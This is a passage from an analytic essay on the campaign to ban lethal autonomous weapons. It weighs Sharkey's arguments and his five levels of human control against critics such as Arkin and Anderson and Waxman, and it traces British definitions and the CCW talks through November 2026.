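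Solovyeva and Hynek show that opponents used the imagery against the campaign, but not that it changed any government's mind. The United States and Russia were developing these technologies and had military reasons to resist a treaty, whatever campaigners called the weapons. They probably had much less to lose from a ban on blinding lasers. Much of the imagery also came from journalists. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who supports a ban, said he had tried to talk them out of using pictures of the Terminator and had "failed miserably". Carpenter, who attended the first CCW meeting on the subject in May 2014, wrote in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) that no campaigner mentioned the Terminator in the debate, and that the speakers who brought up science fiction were defending the weapons.

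Campaigners were not always so restrained. Amnesty International warned in 2015 that killer robots would "not be a thing of science fiction for long". The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) depicted assassinations by weapons that choose their own targets. An article on Portside answered the charge of scaremongering by noting that the necessary components, such as facial recognition and targeting algorithms, already existed. That shows such an attack is possible but doesn't establish that it is likely.

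Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who study international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, have almost the opposite complaint. They worry that futuristic imagery makes people too relaxed about the present. If the problem is a sophisticated robot that nobody has built, governments can wait and see whether anyone builds it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bode and Huelss (2017) wrote that "stupid" autonomous weapons need attention now, a point they credited partly to Sharkey. That year Britain's defence ministry described an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent", which no existing weapon did, so Britain could promise not to develop autonomous weapons without giving anything up.

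Bode and Huelss (2022) add in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms* that militaries are already changing what counts as acceptable by using weapons with more and more autonomous functions, while diplomats argue about whether "fully" autonomous weapons exist. Their criticism applies more to Sharkey's account of a war in 2040 than to most of his work, which is about machines with very little intelligence.

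Some weapons already in service, such as the Phalanx gun and the Harpy drone, attack without a person choosing each target. Sharkey places the Harpy "on the cusp" of autonomy. These well-documented examples show that autonomous attack is not science fiction. But both weapons aim at objects, which may have people inside or next to them.

The evidence is weaker for weapons that pick out people. The best-known case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that may have hunted down fighters in Libya in March 2020. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that such weapons had been in use there and were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. The manufacturer denies that the drone can strike autonomously and says a human stays in the loop. Solovyeva and Hynek point out that it is hard to verify afterwards which mode a drone was in. They also warn that manufacturers may exaggerate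 a weapon's autonomy to sell it, or play it down to avoid criticism.

Recent wars have made autonomous functions much more common. According to Jungherr and colleagues, autonomous drones and ground robots have become an important part of Ukraine's defence against Russia. This alone does not show how many of them choose their own targets, because people also call a drone autonomous when it navigates by itself or follows a target its operator picked, and neither makes it an autonomous weapon. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University, told The Signal (2025) that the killer robots in use were basically early prototypes and that humans still controlled most combat robots remotely. Sharkey was right to expect armies to move away from remote control, though the change has been slow.

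The American air strikes on Iran in 2026 reportedly relied on AI to select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Jungherr and colleagues discuss this as decision support, in which software offers options that people can accept or reject. Such software therefore falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if people have little time to think about each target.

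Critics who called the danger distant in 2013 were partly wrong. As late as 2016, Horowitz wrote in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that autonomous weapons "do not generally exist today". Ten years later, armies routinely use autonomous functions, and the campaign's early start looks less alarmist. Its central fear, of machines that choose which people to kill, still rests more on disputed reports and the direction of the technology than on confirmed attacks.

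### Weapons that might spare civilians

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who debated Sharkey at the CCW in 2014, accused the campaign there of relying on "pathos" and "hype". He argues that soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge, none of which a robot feels. A soldier who is unsure whether someone is armed may also shoot first to be safe, whereas a robot can hold fire until that is clear, because only the machine is at risk. If robots could apply the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

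Arkin does not claim that robots can do this yet. He expects them to work alongside soldiers in "very narrow tactical situations", not to replace soldiers one for one. In his 2014 article on noncombatants, he preferred a moratorium to a ban, so that armies would not deploy the weapons until they had shown that the weapons met legal standards. A critic of Human Rights Watch, writing for E-International Relations, similarly accepts that no computer in the near future could handle the full complexity of war, but thinks that one might still decide better than a frightened human in narrow settings.

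The campaign answers that feelings also restrain soldiers. Stop Killer Robots writes that machines lack the compassion that complex ethical choices require. Both sides are right, since emotion leads some soldiers to murder and others to show mercy, as in Sharkey's story of the funeral. For civilians, it matters which effect is larger, but neither Arkin nor the campaign has measured that.

Sharkey's main answer is that Arkin relies on technology that people only hope for. In 2012 Sharkey blamed such hopes partly on a mythical narrative about what AI can do. He was thus accusing his opponents of confusing AI with science fiction, as they accused the campaign of doing. Bode and Huelss likewise called the ethical superiority of autonomous weapons "still hypothetical" in 2017. They added that the idea could do harm even if it was wrong, because it gives armies another reason to deploy the weapons.

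Progress in AI has weakened this answer considerably. Around the time of the campaign's launch, the Irish newspaper An Phoblacht reported Sharkey's view that robots still could not tell humans from vehicles, let alone combatants from civilians. Software now routinely distinguishes people from vehicles. A targeting module from the Russian manufacturer Kalashnikov can reportedly do so too, and is supposed to avoid firing at unarmed people, though Solovyeva and Hynek advise caution about such claims. General AI models can also describe what the people in a picture seem to be doing, which is much closer to the common sense about a battlefield that Sharkey once thought was furthest off.

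He has adjusted his argument accordingly. In an interview with the journalist Tatyana Kanunnikova for the Russian International Affairs Council, he said that sensors work much better in a laboratory than in the shadows and confusion of battle. An enemy will also try to fool them. Researchers have made self-driving cars ignore stop signs by adding a few marks that people would not notice, and Sharkey suggests that a weapon could similarly mistake a hot dog stand for a tank. These problems are real, but engineers can work on them, and they do not justify how confidently he once dismissed the technology.

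The Iran war points to the problem of outdated intelligence, which better recognition would not solve. Newsweek reports that one American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and that US officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. If the press accounts are correct, a machine without fear or anger, given the same outdated information, would still have attacked the school.

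Sharkey and Arkin also hold the weapons to different standards. Sharkey told Kanunnikova that nobody can guarantee that autonomous weapons would comply with the laws of war. Nobody can guarantee that soldiers will either, and Arkin asks only that the machines do better than soldiers. If the aim is to protect civilians, Arkin's standard makes more sense. But it is hard to apply, because a fair comparison would need evidence from real fighting, which armies could collect only by deploying the weapons that a moratorium is meant to hold back.

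Sharkey and Arkin were once closer than their public debates suggest, since the conditional ban Sharkey proposed in 2008 was in practice a moratorium like Arkin's. Sharkey now wants a permanent prohibition, which doubts about the technology cannot justify because it may keep improving. He has to rely instead on his legal and moral arguments and on the danger of accidental wars.

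## The charges that a ban is ill-defined and unworkable

Critics doubt that a treaty can define the autonomous weapons it would permanently ban, because machines take over from people gradually. They also doubt that a ban would work even if states agreed on the wording, since the armies most likely to build the weapons would refuse to join or would cheat. So far, the UN talks have supported the doubt about compliance more than the doubt about definition.

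### A matter of degree

In their 2013 essay *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the law professors Anderson and Waxman imagine a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town. At first it looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. A later version fires unless the operator vetoes the attack. A still later one fires by itself and asks for permission only when it expects harm to civilians to exceed a set amount. Anderson and Waxman conclude that states will never agree on which step turns the robot into a prohibited weapon.

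They accept that the one-line American definition is easy to state, but it is hard to decide whether an operator has enough of a role for the weapon to count as supervised. If the operator can veto an attack but has no time or information to judge it, the weapon may be autonomous in practice, even if its designers call it supervised.

Lawmakers can draw a line even though autonomy increases gradually, just as they set speed limits. But any line will be partly arbitrary, and manufacturers will design weapons that fall just on the permitted side of it. In reply, Sharkey proposes grading what the person does instead of the machine.

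### Five levels of control

Sharkey proposed five levels of human control in a 2014 paper, adapting them from research on how people supervise machinery. He returned to the subject in a book chapter, *Staying in the loop* (Sharkey, 2016). In April 2018, ICRAC presented a short version, his *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), to the CCW's experts.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
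|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person has the time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | A program picks a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program picks a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
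| 5 | A program picks a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

The verdicts are based on psychology. People reason quickly and automatically when they ride a bicycle, and slowly and deliberately when they make a diplomatic decision. Stress and time pressure disrupt slow reasoning. When people reason quickly, they suppress doubt, invent intentions and tend to accept whatever a computer suggests. An operator may mistake the muckrakes people are loading onto a truck for rifles, or see a man firing a gun and miss the wolf hunting his goats.

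Sharkey argues that it is not enough for a human merely to approve a computer's recommendation. He cites an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with an interface for managing Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation were significantly less accurate when it was wrong. One experiment on allocating missiles is a good reason for caution, but it hardly proves that no form of approval can work. Sharkey also objects to giving operators only a short time to veto an attack, citing the American Patriot system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war and killed three airmen.

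Missile defences do badly on this scale. Operators switch on Iron Dome, Israel's system for intercepting rockets, and can override it. But it detects, evaluates and responds within seconds, so they have little control beyond the switch, as ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* (2014) points out. This puts Iron Dome at level 4 at best. Sharkey still accepts such systems because they fire at military objects, so he needs a rule about targets in addition to his levels. The Patriot, also a missile-defence system, is an awkward case for that rule because it hit crewed aircraft.

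The Harpy, a loitering munition, belongs at level 5 because the person who launches it does not choose which radar it attacks, yet Sharkey considers it only a borderline case. Moyes told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the related Harop was on the boundary of what the campaign would accept, depending on how long it flies, how large an area it covers and how complicated its targets are. Rosert and Sauer, two political scientists in Germany, count the Harpy as fully autonomous in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020). They all agree on how the weapon works, but whether a treaty should prohibit it remains unsettled.

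Software that proposes targets one at a time for a person to approve does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, but Sharkey places it at level 3 of his scale, which he considers unacceptable. It might become acceptable if the software offered several targets and an officer had time to choose, though he warns that people tend to take the top item on a ranked list. States could therefore ban every autonomous weapon and still permit this practice, which may be the more urgent problem. The reported pace of the American strikes on Iran is equivalent to about one target every 86 seconds, though many people may have shared the approvals.

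Taken literally, the guidelines would also rule out much ordinary warfare. Sharkey wants a commander to be fully aware of the target area at the moment of attack, able to react if something changes, and able to call the attack off quickly. Gunners who fire shells over a hill often cannot see the target area, and they cannot call a shell back.

Some lawyers still think that control is easier to regulate than autonomy. *Filling the Empty Box*, a paper for the European Society of International Law, argues that focusing on control lets states sidestep the dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Professor Noam Lubell told the House of Lords in 2023 that he would rather have rules for whatever systems armies use, however anyone defines them. A control standard would still be vague, because someone has to decide how much time to deliberate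 is enough, but lawyers already work with vague standards such as the rule of proportionality.

The charge that a ban has no clear object is therefore too strong. Some weapons are clearly autonomous, and governments could settle the unclear cases if they wanted to, though Britain's record suggests that some would rather leave them unsettled.

### The British definition

The Ministry of Defence used to count a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Sharkey told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2017 that requiring a weapon to be aware and show intention set the standard so high that the definition was effectively meaningless. He told Army Technology that the ministry had picked up a non-technical sense of "autonomous", related to free will. Roboticists call a robot autonomous if it has sensors and only a computer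 program controls it.

The committee agreed with him in April 2018. It called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments and recommended that a panel of military and AI experts bring it into line within eight months. Article 36's *Lords AI committee* warns that Britain could adopt weapons that select and attack targets without acceptable human control but still fall outside its definition.

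In June the UK Government replied that the ministry had "no plans to change the definition", and noted that the CCW's experts had not agreed on one either. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, objected that the British definition was hindering agreement in the CCW talks. "This expert discussion will never end," he told the Lords that November (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018).

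Campaigners were less eager than the committee for a new definition. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) welcomed an annex to a ministry paper that treated autonomy as relative to a task. But it advised Britain to decide what human control it would insist on before redefining autonomous weapons.

By the second Lords inquiry, in 2023, the ministry had no operational definition. Sharkey told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that Britain usually said it would not develop autonomous weapons and so did not need to support a ban. He called this "extremely blinkered", because it did nothing to stop less responsible states. That December the committee asked the government to define fully autonomous weapons much as the United States does, with a separate category for partial autonomy.

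The UK government refused to adopt an official definition. According to the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), people in the debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, which would be "a threat to UK Defence interests". This objection is to the possible consequences of a definition, so it doesn't support the claim that one can't be written.

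The Ministry of Defence also made the better argument that a definition based on what a system could do might cover weapons whose users never allow them to act autonomously. The sentry guns on the Korean border are an example. A treaty could deal with this by regulating use, though compliance would then be harder to check.

In the same document the ministry endorsed "meaningful human control", the campaign's standard. But the ministry counts human judgement at every stage of a system's life, including design and testing, whereas Sharkey's levels concern only the person who decides on the attack. Britain and the campaign can therefore use the same phrase but disagree about which weapons satisfy it.

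### Would states comply?

Anderson and Waxman expect military pressure to push armies towards autonomy. Aircraft may eventually manoeuvre too quickly for a human to control, and an army whose radio links can be jammed has a reason to let its drones act alone. Civilian industry is developing much of the same technology for cars and care robots, so a state that joined a ban could easily keep the means to break it. They think a ban would have little influence on the states most likely to build the weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Anderson raises the same objection to the moratorium Heyns proposed in 2013.

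Anderson and Waxman would rather rely on existing law. They want states to carry out the weapons reviews that the 1977 protocol requires, and the United States to be more open about its own standards so that other countries can adopt them. Over time, they argue, shared expectations would make it politically damaging to sell or use an unlawful weapon. They also warn that it is easy to build an autonomous weapon that ignores the law, but difficult to build one that obeys it in the hardest conditions.

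Their alternative has much the same weakness as a ban, because an informal norm is unlikely to restrain a government willing to break a treaty. Weapons reviews are also often secret. At the 2023 hearing of the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, Lord Browne said that about 174 states had accepted the duty to review weapons but only eight appeared to do it, and that Britain published nothing about its reviews. Moyes added that a review tests a weapon only against existing law, so it cannot provide a missing rule, such as how well users must understand what will trigger their weapon.

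Anderson and Waxman make a stronger argument when they warn that new technology could quickly make a treaty obsolete. Moyes and Sharkey would avoid this by leaving the technology out of the rules. The duties that Moyes wants to place on users would apply to any kind of AI. But governments would have more room to argue about whether they had met those duties.

### Checking the software

Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval depends on its software. Rosert and Sauer note that an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely operated one. Armies keep the software secret, and even if inspectors found an approval step in the code, an army could remove it with an update before or during a war.

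Checking compliance after an attack is more promising. A treaty could require armies to keep tamper-proof records of who approved each strike, and investigators could ask for them when someone alleged a violation. But a government at war might refuse to hand them over. Also, the records would show only that someone had pressed a button, whereas Sharkey's standard requires that person to have thought about the target.

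Supporters of a ban can reply that states have banned weapons without reliable inspections. For example, the protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system. The relevance of that precedent depends on how else states might notice a violation.

### Landmines and blinding lasers

Campaigners often point to landmines. Moyes told the Lords that the military case an army can make for an automatic sentry gun is much the same as the one armies once made for anti-personnel mines. Negotiators on the mine treaty rejected the argument that extra technology could make mines acceptable.

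Canada launched those negotiations in 1996, after the CCW had produced only a weak agreement. Only states that supported a ban had full voting rights, and they could decide by a two-thirds majority. The negotiations took 14 months. Rosert and Sauer write that the resulting treaty has almost stopped the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines, and that it has influenced even states that never joined. The treaty's record is the best evidence that a ban can work without the great powers.

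The precedent has weakened since they wrote. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia, which is not a member. Their decision supports the critics' argument that a ban is hard to sustain when a dangerous neighbour stays outside it.

Blinding lasers are a closer parallel in some ways. States banned them within the CCW in 1995, before armies had deployed them widely, and the United States went from opposing the ban to leading support for it. The protocol also shows how to deal with a technology that has many uses. It prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep the ones they use to measure distances and guide bombs. The parallel is weaker in another respect, because people could easily imagine being blinded, while autonomous weapons kill with the same bullets and explosives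 as other weapons.

Rosert and Sauer think the campaign copied these earlier successes where they do not fit. They make this criticism as supporters of binding rules, and Sauer belongs to ICRAC. Mine campaigners could show photographs of people who had lost limbs and cite how many there were. But autonomy causes no characteristic injury, and it is a function armies can add to almost any weapon and use to varying degrees. Rosert and Sauer also expect better technology to undermine the argument that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants.

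They propose that the campaign shift to arguing mainly from human dignity, ask for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon, and press the CCW to decide by majority vote instead of moving the talks elsewhere.

The argument from dignity would still apply if the technology improved, but Anderson and Waxman dispute it. They hold that what matters morally is how well the decision-maker behaves, whether it is a person or a machine. The proposed duty of control was good advice, but the campaign had already begun to follow it. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that the duty appears in the campaign's 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty, and Sharkey called for a "positive obligation" in 2018 comments to Army Technology.

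Majority voting is the least convincing of the three. The convention does not strictly require consensus, but states that benefit from the custom of consensus would fight to keep it. A CCW protocol also binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could decline to join even if a majority outvoted it.

### The talks up to November 2026

The CCW held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in 2017. In August 2018 the group adopted a set of possible guiding principles, including one, quoted by ESIL, that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. For years the group had a mandate only to discuss the subject and report back. In November 2019 states asked it to consider "aspects of the normative and operational framework", but this did not commit any state to negotiating a treaty.

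Support for a ban grew from five states in 2014 to 22 in 2017, according to Army Technology, and to 30 by 2020, according to Rosert and Sauer. In June 2023 Moyes urged Britain to back a planned UN General Assembly resolution that would ask every country for its views. Britain voted for it, the Assembly adopted it that December, and the talks in Geneva continued.

On 21 November 2026 the CCW's review conference agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. Around 100 states wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

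The decision is evidence against the claim that definitions make any agreement impossible. Governments that had argued for years about what autonomy means agreed to write rules for it, though they could still fail. But Anderson and Waxman predicted in 2013 that the states most likely to develop the weapons would resist a treaty, and the positions of the United States, Russia and Israel support that prediction. Moyes told the Lords in 2023 that he expected a legal instrument within three to five years. If the experts take their full two years, they will finish slightly later than he expected, and may produce only a political declaration.

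The states that want binding rules could then negotiate their own treaty, as the opponents of landmines did. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early for that, because they estimated that such a process needs about a third of the world's states, including influential ones, and a government willing to lead it. Around 100 states, roughly half the total, now want binding rules, so the number of states is no longer the obstacle, although some of them may not want a complete ban.

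Talks outside the CCW would remove the veto, and the states taking part would have to settle on a definition. The resulting treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel, so it would have to influence them through stigma, as the landmine treaty influenced some states that stayed out. But mines leave evidence in the ground and in the injuries of their victims. If a country let its drones choose their own targets, it could say that a person had approved each attack, and outsiders would find it very hard to prove otherwise.
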